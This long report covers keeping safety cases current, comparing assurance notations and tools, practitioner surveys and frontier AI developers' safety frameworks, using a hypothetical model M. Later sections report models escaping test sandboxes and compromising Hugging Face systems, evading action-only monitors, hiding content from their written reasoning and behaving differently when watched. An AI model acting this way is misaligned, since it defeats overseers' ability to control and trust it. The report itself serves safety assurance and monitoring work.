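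Since there is no good fallback, most of the effort has to go into preventing the loss. A monitor for unusually large transfers from the servers that hold the weights would be more useful than one for published copies. It would work better still if the servers limited how quickly anyone could move data out.

### What the conditions leave out

Like any monitor, a ConSert covers only what its writers anticipated. For example, a customer could transfer some of M's ability to a different model by training that model on M's answers. This wouldn't involve M's weights or the fine-tuning service, so every condition in the listing could remain true.

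The monitor must also be able to observe the condition. The fine-tuning setting is easy to read, but a thief could keep M's weights private for months or share them with only a small group, and NoPublicCopy would still appear to be true. Treating unknown values as false doesn't help, because the search returns a definite but misleading answer, "nothing found". In their paper on DDIs, Schneider and colleagues listed partial observability and uncertainty as open problems.

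Finally, the developer has to detect the failure and respond before harm can occur:

```
time to detect + time to respond < time until harm
```

A farmer can wait while a tractor and baler check each other's certificates, but cars approaching a crossroads don't have time for a long calculation. Suppose M's monitor reads the fine-tuning setting every hour, reacts after two bad readings out of three, and then takes 10 minutes to block the new versions. If fine-tuning opens just after a reading, the block will take effect about 2 hours and 10 minutes later. A customer who can train and start using a version in 90 minutes could then use an untested model for about 40 minutes.

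The developer could take readings more often, but it would be safer to block every new version by default and release it only when a test result arrives. If the monitor were slow or broken, customers would then wait for the new version instead of getting an untested one.

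## How do the proposed extensions compare, and who uses them?

No method described so far answers all five questions about M's safety case. Researchers have tested most of the methods only on prototypes, simulations or worked examples, and have found few practitioners who connect a safety case to live data.

In the table below, "by hand" means a person has to make the entry or judgement, and a dash means the proposal is mainly about something else.

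| Method | Live data | Dates | Conditions | Change carried upward | History | Largest system tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSN Version 3 | In text | In text | As goals or assumptions | By hand | By hand | General industrial use |
| SACM 2.3 | Address only | No expiry date | As preconditions | By hand | Evidence only | SACM models in ACCESS (below) |
| SACM 2.4 beta | Address, plus a rule as text | Optional | Optional | Partly | Optional | Small examples in the drafts |
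| OntoGSN | Through queries | By age | As assumptions | From assumptions | – | Fifteen test questions |
| Operational dialectic argument | Yes | Through triggers | Through triggers | By hand | – | Worked example of a driverless car |
| ACCESS | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Models with 5,689 elements |
| Denney and Pai's risk model | Yes | – | – | As a change in risk | – | Aircraft that steers itself on a runway |
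| Herd and Heinemann's confidence rule | Yes | Suggested | – | As a change in confidence | – | Simulated traffic-cone detector |
| Checkable safety cases | – | By version | – | Marks claims to recheck | – | Vehicle platoons |
| Murphy and colleagues' method | – | – | By configuration | Yes | – | Example of a driver-assistance system |
| ConSerts | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Examples of farm machines and a robot arm |
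| ENTRUST | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Simulated underwater vehicle with six sensors |
| Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework | Planned | – | Planned | By hand | Logs and version numbers | Nuclear inspection robot |

Six of the ten proposals listed below the standards use live data, but none gives an evidence item its own end date. This is probably because most of their examples are vehicles and robots, whose sensors produce data many times a second and whose design evidence lasts about as long as the design. M's filter audit, by contrast, is weekly, and its main test loses value as evidence without any visible change. The SACM 2.4 beta is the only method in the table with a proper field for expiry, but it has had the least practical testing.

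The proposals are also weak on history. ENTRUST stores each version of the argument because it generates them automatically, but most of the others focus on whether the argument holds now. Knowing that is enough for a robot that has to decide whether to stop, but not for an investigator who needs to know what M's developer believed in June.

ACCESS has the largest number in the last column, but that number comes from a speed test on stored models, not from live use. GSN has been used far more in industry than the others, but it provides the least information that software can process.

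M's developer could combine a validity period for the attack-task test, a runtime rule for the audit and a ConSert for access to M. None of the trials in the table tested such a combination, and the developer would have to make sure that all three methods used the same definition of "defeated".

### Should the standard hold the dates and rules?

A developer could build such a combination in two ways. It could put the dates, data links and rules in the safety case file, using fields that the standard defines, or it could keep the argument short and stable and hold everything that changes in separate tools that refer to it. The two sides seldom answer each other directly, so their disagreement shows up mostly in what people build.

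The argument for the first approach is that other people can check the file. OMG's draft *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.4* returns to the example of Bill and his yellow coat, where the inference that Bill is the killer should succeed only if the period when he had the coat overlaps with the sighting of the coat at the crime. Software can check this if the file includes both periods. Similarly, a regulator without access to the developer's tools could check whether the period covered by M's test overlaps with the period when customers were using the tested version.

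This approach makes the standard larger and harder to implement. OMG's draft conformance text for 2.4 adds six optional parts, which tool makers can support in 64 combinations. The standard is also slow to correct. By 2018, SACM had dropped its field for the expiry date of evidence, and OMG is only now restoring it, in a beta version.

One argument for the second approach is that a safety case has to persuade a human reader. Four of the 19 practitioners Diemert interviewed disliked structured notations, and one worried that syntax details distract people from the argument. Dates and rules would add syntax. Keeping the data in a separate tool also lets the developer change the format of its audit log without changing the approved argument.

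Evidence kept in a separate tool can become disconnected from the safety argument. The developer might replace its monitoring software and leave the safety case with a broken link. A regulator might receive the diagram without permission to open the log. Even if everything works, someone has to keep the two records consistent, and readers have to know which record to trust when the two differ.

OMG's compromise makes the new fields optional, so M's expiry date could still be lost when data moves between two tools that conform to the standard. SACM 2.3 already allows a similar loss, because a tool can conform to the argument part without supporting the part that stores evidence, so it need not preserve even the date of M's test.

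The dispute looks easier to settle one field at a time. An end date is small, means the same thing to everyone and rarely needs revising, so there is little reason to exclude it from the standard. An executable rule needs a programming language, which standards bodies are poorly placed to maintain. M's developer could instead keep the code for its 1% rule in a separate tool and record in the safety case which version applies.

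The objection about readability applies to the diagram, which doesn't have to show every field in the file. An optional part of SACM 2.4 stores readable views of a case as tables or diagrams. Any view that an approver signs should still include the end dates, or the approver may not realise that the approval depends on them.

### What practitioners use

Diemert's 19 interviewees had all worked on real assurance cases and averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. Fifteen had used GSN and 13 had used ordinary prose, but at most two had used SACM (Diemert reports the smallest groups as "two or fewer" to protect privacy). Six gave a "live" model of assurance as a reason for preparing a case, but at most two had used performance indicators to assess confidence in a case.

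He compares his results with five earlier studies, by Törner and Öhman, Nair et al., Doss and Kelly, Cheng et al. and Almendra et al.

| Study | People asked | Most relevant finding |
|---|---|---|
| Törner and Öhman, 2008 | 10 engineers at Swedish car companies | They worried about the extra work |
| Nair et al., 2012 | 52 practitioners | They rarely used structured notations |
| Doss and Kelly, 2016 | 31 practitioners | 90% thought it important to re-evaluate a case regularly |
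| Cheng et al., 2018 | 9 experts | Problems included managing change, scale and tool support |
| Almendra et al., 2022 | 31 practitioners and researchers | 52% used GSN and 26% used prose |
| Diemert, 2024 | 19 practitioners | At most two used SACM |

Practitioners seem to agree that a safety case should be updated as its system changes, but far fewer seem to have the means to do this. The samples are too small and too different to show how large the gap is. Diemert recruited participants through his professional network, and 13 of the 19 were in North America. He also asked how they assess confidence, so participants who monitor a system but don't consider that confidence assessment may not have mentioned it.

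The interviews are more informative about why people avoid particular methods. Thirteen practitioners knew of numerical confidence methods but had never used one on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of them. Some of these methods need two to four inputs for each element of the argument, so a real case Diemert mentions, with about 500 elements, would need 1,000 to 2,000 numbers. In a dynamic safety case, somebody would also have to keep those numbers current. Extra work was the most common barrier to assessing confidence, named by 13 people.

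Challenges have been much more successful. Twelve practitioners had used them, and one said that their organisation found about 25 problems that it had previously missed. But the interviewees disagreed about whether to keep a challenge in the argument after resolving it. Some thought that keeping it increases confidence, while others feared criticism from readers who don't know the technique. The second group therefore has an incentive to delete resolved challenges, even though M's response team would need that history.

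Security engineers have related problems. Welzel, Wohlrab and Mohamad (2024), in *Increasing the Confidence in Security Assurance Cases using Game Theory*, interviewed four practitioners, three of them from the car industry, about keeping security cases in step with running systems. They identified seven challenges:

- engineers have to fix the scope of the system before they know what it will face
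- systems and their surroundings are too complex to plan for every threat
- companies undervalue security assurance during design
- the documentation can't adapt while the system runs
- people make mistakes, both in analysing attacks and in responding to them
- decisions during an attack pass through many teams and levels of management
- companies organise the maintenance of security cases badly

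Only the fourth is directly about the security case as a document. A new date field would not help a company whose teams don't tell one another about changes. The interviewees also reported that security cases usually lack traceability and version control. A better format could support both, but people would still have to choose to use them.

Welzel and colleagues then designed a claim that changes during an attack. It states which defence is currently best, such as deploying a decoy system. The evidence comes from a game-theoretic model that assigns a probability to each type of attacker and a payoff to each outcome, then selects the defence with the highest expected payoff. In their example, a fictional banking app has a 60% chance of facing a basic attacker and a 40% chance of facing an advanced one.

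The same four practitioners, who had helped to define the problem, judged the result potentially effective, depending on how a company implemented it. This is only mild support, and it isn't independent. The recommended defence is also only as good as a security expert's estimates of the payoffs, so a precise recommendation during an attack could easily look more reliable than it is.

### Which tools support the new features?

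The gsn2x manual is inconsistent about whether the tool supports GSN's dialectic extension. It lists core GSN and assurance claim points as fully supported and the dialectic extension as "not planned", but it also has a page on drawing challenges, so the list is probably out of date. Anyone choosing a tool for M should try the extension instead of relying on the list.

Diemert has added Certus, his language for expressing confidence, to a tool called Socrates. Certus handles challenges, but Diemert's arguments use Eliminative Argumentation, a notation built around doubts, so this work does not count as support for GSN's extension.

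ACME and the University of York's Isabelle/SACM are useful research tools that work with SACM, but they don't show that two suppliers' products can exchange a complete case. A convincing demonstration would export M's case from one product, import it into another and show that the March test's expiry date is still there.

Tool makers have had little time to add the 2.4 features. In mid-June 2026, three months before the beta, OMG still listed all 59 of the revision's issues as open.

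### Can a self-updating safety case become paperwork?

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, is the best-known criticism of safety cases as paperwork. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds and handed the case over for signature during a PowerPoint session. According to Haddon-Cave, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He concluded that military safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security.

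He warns that authors using GSN can end up looking only for support, because the top goal is usually that the system is safe. He also warns that the diagrams can become too complex to question, and he has seen some that were yards long.

Software that updates a safety case could make these problems worse. Suppose M's developer checks the fine-tuning setting every hour, compares the expiry date with the calendar every day and audits the filter every week. These three supports would produce more than 9,000 results a year, nearly all of them "no change". People may stop reading the results, and a current date on every page could make an unread safety case seem well maintained. Haddon-Cave cites the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector complained that auditors chased paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground. A program that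 only compares two files works faster than those auditors, but it also checks only the records.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and thinks they should be "a living thing". He recommended a single, concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, which its operators and maintainers would help write and keep up to date. Automatic updates would help keep the document current, but they wouldn't make it shorter or involve the people who know the system best.

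Critics also disagree about how much the Nimrod proves. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators, including one by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. In a review of a paper by Leveson, Wilkinson argues that the paper doesn't show that safety cases fail, gives too much space to the Nimrod and overlooks published data from the North Sea. Neither one badly run safety case nor the fall in North Sea accidents is enough to show whether the method works. This evidence is also about conventional safety cases, so little of it applies to ones that update themselves.

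The best defence of dynamic safety cases is that they can give people less to read. M's 9,000 results contain only a few changes of status, such as the bad audit, the expired test and the opening of fine-tuning. The software could keep routine results in a log and send people a short message about each change, naming the claims it affects. It could also block approval of any case with open risks. That might have prevented the signing of the Nimrod safety case, if somebody had honestly recorded the risks as open.

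M's developer can test whether people read these messages, much as its red team tests the reviewers with planted requests. Twice a year, the developer could send a false notice, without warning the response team, that a piece of evidence has expired. It could then measure how long the team takes to notice the message and name the claims that depend on that evidence.

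## How do frontier AI developers keep their safety arguments current?

The leading AI developers keep their safety arguments current mainly by writing new reports at fixed intervals, before a major release, or after something goes wrong. The reports are prose arranged by type of risk, so when one test result goes out of date, readers have to work out which conclusions depended on it. The companies have promised to watch for such changes. Outsiders have a harder time seeing how the companies respond to them, although there were several examples in 2026.

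### How safety cases reached frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides a safety case for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sample case, the objective is to keep the annual chance that the system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million.

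The scope of the sample case includes a rule for when to replace it. The case leaves a margin for one year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, and another for further training, measured relative to the computing power used in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training). Once improvements exceed these margins, the developer has to prepare a new case. Further training is easy to measure, but the margin for scaffolding and prompting is based on a forecast, and a single new technique could exceed it within a month.

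Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy lists shortfalls that the company found in an October 2024 review (Anthropic, 2026). One was that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin its policy mentioned for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic added that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took up safety cases at about the same time, and Buhl, Hilton and colleagues explain the method in a post on its behalf. Most companies, however, started with safety frameworks. A framework is a company's plan for managing risk across all its models, whereas a safety case covers one system. As of late 2024, 16 companies had committed to publishing frameworks and four had done so.

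### What the companies have promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. The information can be up to 30 days old at publication. A report published on 1 July could therefore describe the situation on 1 June, and if the next report appeared on 1 January, that information would be seven months old by then.

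Anthropic also promises an extra analysis in two situations. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish. Both triggers concern new models, so if researchers find a better way to test an old model, the policy allows Anthropic to wait until the next Risk Report to address it.

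The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide how to act on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic promises to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" when its practice departs from what a report describes. This is weaker than its earlier policy, which committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic says it made the change because, if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones will determine how fast AI advances. It still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't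 make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, when a claim fails, the company discloses the failure and two executives decide whether to pause.

Under the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), one of OpenAI's two frameworks, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development.

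The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It includes something closer to a validity condition than anything in Anthropic's policy. For each model, OpenAI promises to write down why the risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". An engineer could turn some of these conditions into the kind of check that a ConSert uses. But the framework doesn't require anyone to attach a monitor to them, and people may forget a condition written in a long report.

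Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" most directly. In February 2025, it described a process for models that reach "critical capability levels", the points at which it expects severe risks without extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company develops safeguards and a safety case together, and a corporate governance body reviews the case. The company releases the model generally only if that body approves, and it keeps reviewing and updating both the safeguards and the case after release.

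Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is dated 17 April 2026. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds it an improvement overall, but considers the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. This dependence is a serious weakness for a safety case that changes after release, because the company itself would decide whether new evidence matters and whether the revised argument is good enough.

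| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a new assessment | A significantly more capable or riskier model | Grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk no longer holds | A planned general release, then review after deployment |
| Interval | A report every 3 to 6 months | A decision every 6 months on whether to update | Continuing review |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
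| If a claim fails | Disclosure, then a decision by the same two executives | A new risk assessment, then an updated report | Before release, the governance body can withhold approval |
| Form of the argument | Prose by threat, with one date for the whole report | A written justification with conditions | Chapters by risk and capability level |

None of these forms resembles a GSN diagram or a SACM file. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is typical. Its chapter on misuse is divided by type of weapon or attack, and the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons goes from threat modelling through the tests of each capability level to a conclusion. This order suits readers who want to know about one kind of risk, but is less convenient for those who learn that a testing method is flawed and want to find every conclusion that used it.

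Anthropic's and OpenAI's triggers would apply differently to M's problems. The expired attack-task test and the bad filter audit concern a model already on the market, so neither would require an extra analysis under Anthropic's policy. Fine-tuning might require one if a customer's version turned out to be much more capable. Under OpenAI's wording, the bad audit and the opening of fine-tuning would both be good reasons to reassess M. The expired test is a harder case because an expiry date provides no new evidence, so only a regular check would catch it.

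### Duties under European and Californian rules

OpenAI's regular check comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's framework paraphrases the code's requirements, and other signatories may interpret them differently.

In that paraphrase, OpenAI has to update a model's safety report if it has good reason to think something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks. OpenAI gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The update follows a new risk assessment. OpenAI gives no deadline for the assessment or the update, and no rule for whether customers keep access in the meantime.

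For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers one unnecessary in any of these cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's own criteria

If M's developer followed this schedule and dated its report 1 March, the check would fall on 1 September, four days after the attack-task test expired. Attack methods may have improved since March, but under a loose reading of the first exception, the developer could skip the update because M itself had not changed. It would then not have to look for improved attack methods, the kind of change that is hardest to notice.

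The second exception depends on a plan to replace the model. If the new model is delayed by three months, the old one stays in use with an old report unless someone remembers to reconsider the exception.

In its framework, OpenAI treats California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mainly as a duty to keep the general plan up to date. OpenAI promises to assess the whole framework at least once every 12 months, under both the Californian and the European rules, and to publish material changes with its reasons within 30 days. It applies the "materially undermined" test only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. So, as OpenAI reads its obligations, the European code does more than the Californian law to keep the argument about each model current.

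Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, so both it and OpenAI have one text for regulators and another for their own policy. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework on 28 May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Less than three months later, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

### How evidence about real models has gone out of date

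Most documented cases involve a developer learning that a model could do more than it had thought. In the 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated those abilities. Even so, the scores were weaker evidence of an upper limit than they appeared to be.

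In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. But a type of test that had settled the question for earlier models was, in effect, no longer enough. Anthropic reported that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

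OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model changed quickly. In August 2026 the company thought that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. By 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The condition about tools matters because testing the model without them would not show what a customer's fully equipped version can do.

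OpenAI now treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. This principle is sound, but it means that one round of testing can't by itself establish M's first support, which is an upper bound ("at most 10% of the tasks"). To support that bound, the developer would need to add a margin for better methods, like the one in GovAI's sample case, and justify its size.

Underestimating a model can also weaken other parts of the argument. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that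 escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring that should have revealed this mistake was therefore missing. This happened in testing, before any release, but a deployed system could fail in the same way if its developer reserved the best monitoring for the models it thought most dangerous.

As evidence about filters ages, it can come to overstate or understate how well they work. According to the UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's red team found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak (a single trick that works on almost any request) rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

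In a safety case, "a skilled team needs at least five hours to get round the filter" is a better claim than "nobody can get round it", which would have been false for all these systems. That time applies only to one version of the safeguards and to what attackers knew at that point. Once somebody publishes a working trick, the next attacker needs only the time it takes to copy it. Anthropic allows for this in its policy, where it says it expects its safeguards to keep meeting their standard but doesn't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

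### When new models are harder to monitor

In the cases above, developers learned something new about a model's abilities or its safeguards. A subtler problem arises when a monitor stays the same but the models it watches change. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

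Developers often use one AI model to monitor another model's actions, and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring the chain of thought but warned that this method might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. A safety case that relies on the chain of thought assumes that the model has to write down its reasoning to do anything difficult, and that what it writes reflects what it is doing.

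AISI's tests put pressure on both assumptions, and on monitors that see only actions. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives these figures:

| Test | Earlier models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm, when the monitor saw only actions | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) and 32% (a model code-named DERWENT) |

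AISI told the models to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. It escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, or about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

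In a third test, AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were explicitly told to omit the content, and it has no figures for how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

These results show that a detection rate measured on last year's model can be badly wrong for this year's, though they don't show that deployed models are escaping. In the technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated. They had expected some weakening because AISI published a report in May on how oversight of AI systems might degrade.

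OpenAI reached a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The study looks at two abilities that make monitoring harder: reasoning without writing it down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models improve at the first as their basic training makes them better at predicting text, and after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can strengthen the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

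OpenAI also calls monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases. By its own account, then, ordinary work to improve a model tends to weaken a main support for the argument that the model is safe. As with M's filter audit, a developer can't detect this loss from a lack of alarms. The developer has to measure the detection rate again for each new model, and probably after any large round of reinforcement learning, by giving the model something to hide and checking whether the monitor finds it.

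AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored, so a developer can't be sure that a model will behave in use as it does in such a test.

### What the companies have been seen to do

Anthropic has the longest public record. In its October 2024 review, it voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, a trivial delay that it attributed to work on better testing. But it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months so that future tests would not be rushed.

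Anthropic has kept some promises about particular models, such as the sabotage report for Opus 4.6. By April 2026 it had also met two goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, however, that the company describes these goals as "no hard commitments". The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic logs each change, which helps readers of an old Risk Report work out which rules applied at the time. About once a year, it plans to pay an outside firm to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

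OpenAI took its most visible actions after the Hugging Face incident. According to Constantin, it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. It also made new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word), is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing cost. Few commitments in a framework have such a measurable computing cost, and a company that runs this monitoring every day is doing more than one that promises to review its safeguards regularly.

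In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a month later on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The requirement would move the safety argument to before deployment, but its evidence would change even faster than after release, because training alters the model continuously.

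On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A long safety report followed in October. The decision fits the process Google DeepMind described in 2025, in which release depends on approval, but it came before general release, so it is not an example of a company reopening a safety case after release.

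The other episodes don't provide one either. OpenAI's pauses followed an incident during testing, and Anthropic's sabotage report accompanied a new model. An outsider therefore has little basis for predicting what any of these companies would do in M's position on 29 August, with a popular model in service, an expired test and no sign of trouble.

Better evidence may come from people with access to the companies' internal work. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees and rules for publishing results. If the assessors stay long enough to see a test result go out of date, they could report how long the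 company took to notice and what it did next.

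## What would a frontier AI safety case need from its notation?

The notation for a frontier AI safety case needs a place to record details that company reports often leave readers to work out, such as which version a test covered, when its result expires and who has to act. Two 2026 papers help to identify these needs. One offers a pattern for arguing about a system that keeps changing, and the other argues that frontier AI researchers have neglected much of what safety engineers already know.

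### A pattern for continuous change

Researchers at the University of Ottawa and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and found that at most 10% linked claims to operational monitoring and decisions about the system.

They sort claims into three types. An assertion-based claim is that a system is safe, or at least as safe as some alternative. A constraint-based claim is that it is safe within stated limits, and a capability-based claim is that it is safe because it cannot do certain things. They also distinguish five kinds of reasoning, all of which M's argument could use:

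| Reasoning | How it works | Example from M |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | The conclusion follows from rules or design | The service has no fine-tuning option, so customers cannot fine-tune M |
| Inductive | Test results generalise to similar cases | M failed most of the test tasks, so it would fail most similar attacks |
| Abductive | The best explanation of a failure guides the repair | Most of the 18 missed requests used one new trick, so the filter has a gap there |
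| Statistical | A measurement comes with its uncertainty | With 4 misses in 1,000, the true miss rate is probably below 1% |
| Analogical | A similar system was safe | The new version closely resembles the tested one |

The seven families of evidence are tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operating data, and studies of a model's internal workings. They age differently, so a single expiry rule would not suit them all. A proof holds until the design changes, while operating data start to lose value as soon as they are collected.

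In the continuous-evolution pattern, the top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Three arguments support it:

1. The developer followed a verified procedure for making and reversing updates (deductive).
2. The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests (inductive).
3. The safety performance indicators stay within limits that the developer set in advance (statistical).

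An audit trail shows that somebody rechecked and approved the updated case.

The second argument is too weak as worded. If M's old filter missed 4 of 1,000 requests and a new one missed 11, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the miss rate had almost tripled and passed the 1% limit. The CSIRO team has a better test in another of its patterns, which is for systems with no correct answers to check against. The developer sets the largest acceptable increase in risk beforehand and must show, with stated confidence, that the real increase is smaller. The team's case study, on an AI system that helps score government tenders, uses that pattern and does not try the continuous-evolution pattern.

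### What frontier safety cases leave out

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That justification works only if the researchers also adopt those industries' methods, and Feakins and colleagues think the researchers have adopted too few of them.

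The biggest omission from a typical frontier safety case is everything that happens before release. The case starts with a finished model and argues that tests found nothing unacceptable. Aerospace engineers instead argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, with testing as one step among many. For an AI model, those decisions could include removing information about chemical weapons from the training data. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards first, eliminate or reduce them, and record who accepts the remaining risk.

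Feakins and colleagues also object that Goemans and colleagues' template rests a claim of no risk from new kinds of cyberattack directly on evidence, without an argument. The objection is fair because the step from a few test results to "no risk" is large. But GSN allows a goal to rest directly on a solution, and several goals in Feakins and colleagues' own diagram do so.

That diagram covers two hazards: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, and one that only appears to share its developer's aims. It shows controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards. It has no expiry dates or version numbers, so it would be no easier to keep current than M's GSN argument.

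Nobody appears to have published a direct reply. A defender could point out that the field is already moving this way, since OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before a training run continues. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier made a different objection, that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that writing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

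The best support for their view comes from a practical trial reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers applied established methods to Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. One premise was that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert. The reviewers found a counterexample in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth.

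### What each evidence item has to record

Customers use a frontier model as part of a larger system, with prompts, tools and filters that the developer can change separately. Each evidence item must therefore name the exact combination that the developer tested. *Lessons from External Review* reports that it was unclear whether DeepMind's claim covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards.

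Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register in which each item lists the components it depends on and how much each one matters. A change then has a proportionate effect:

| Size of the change | In a critical component | In a relevant component | In a peripheral component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | A person checks the evidence | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Minor | The developer repeats the test | A person checks the evidence | Nothing happens |
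| Major | The evidence stops counting | The developer repeats the test | A person checks the evidence |

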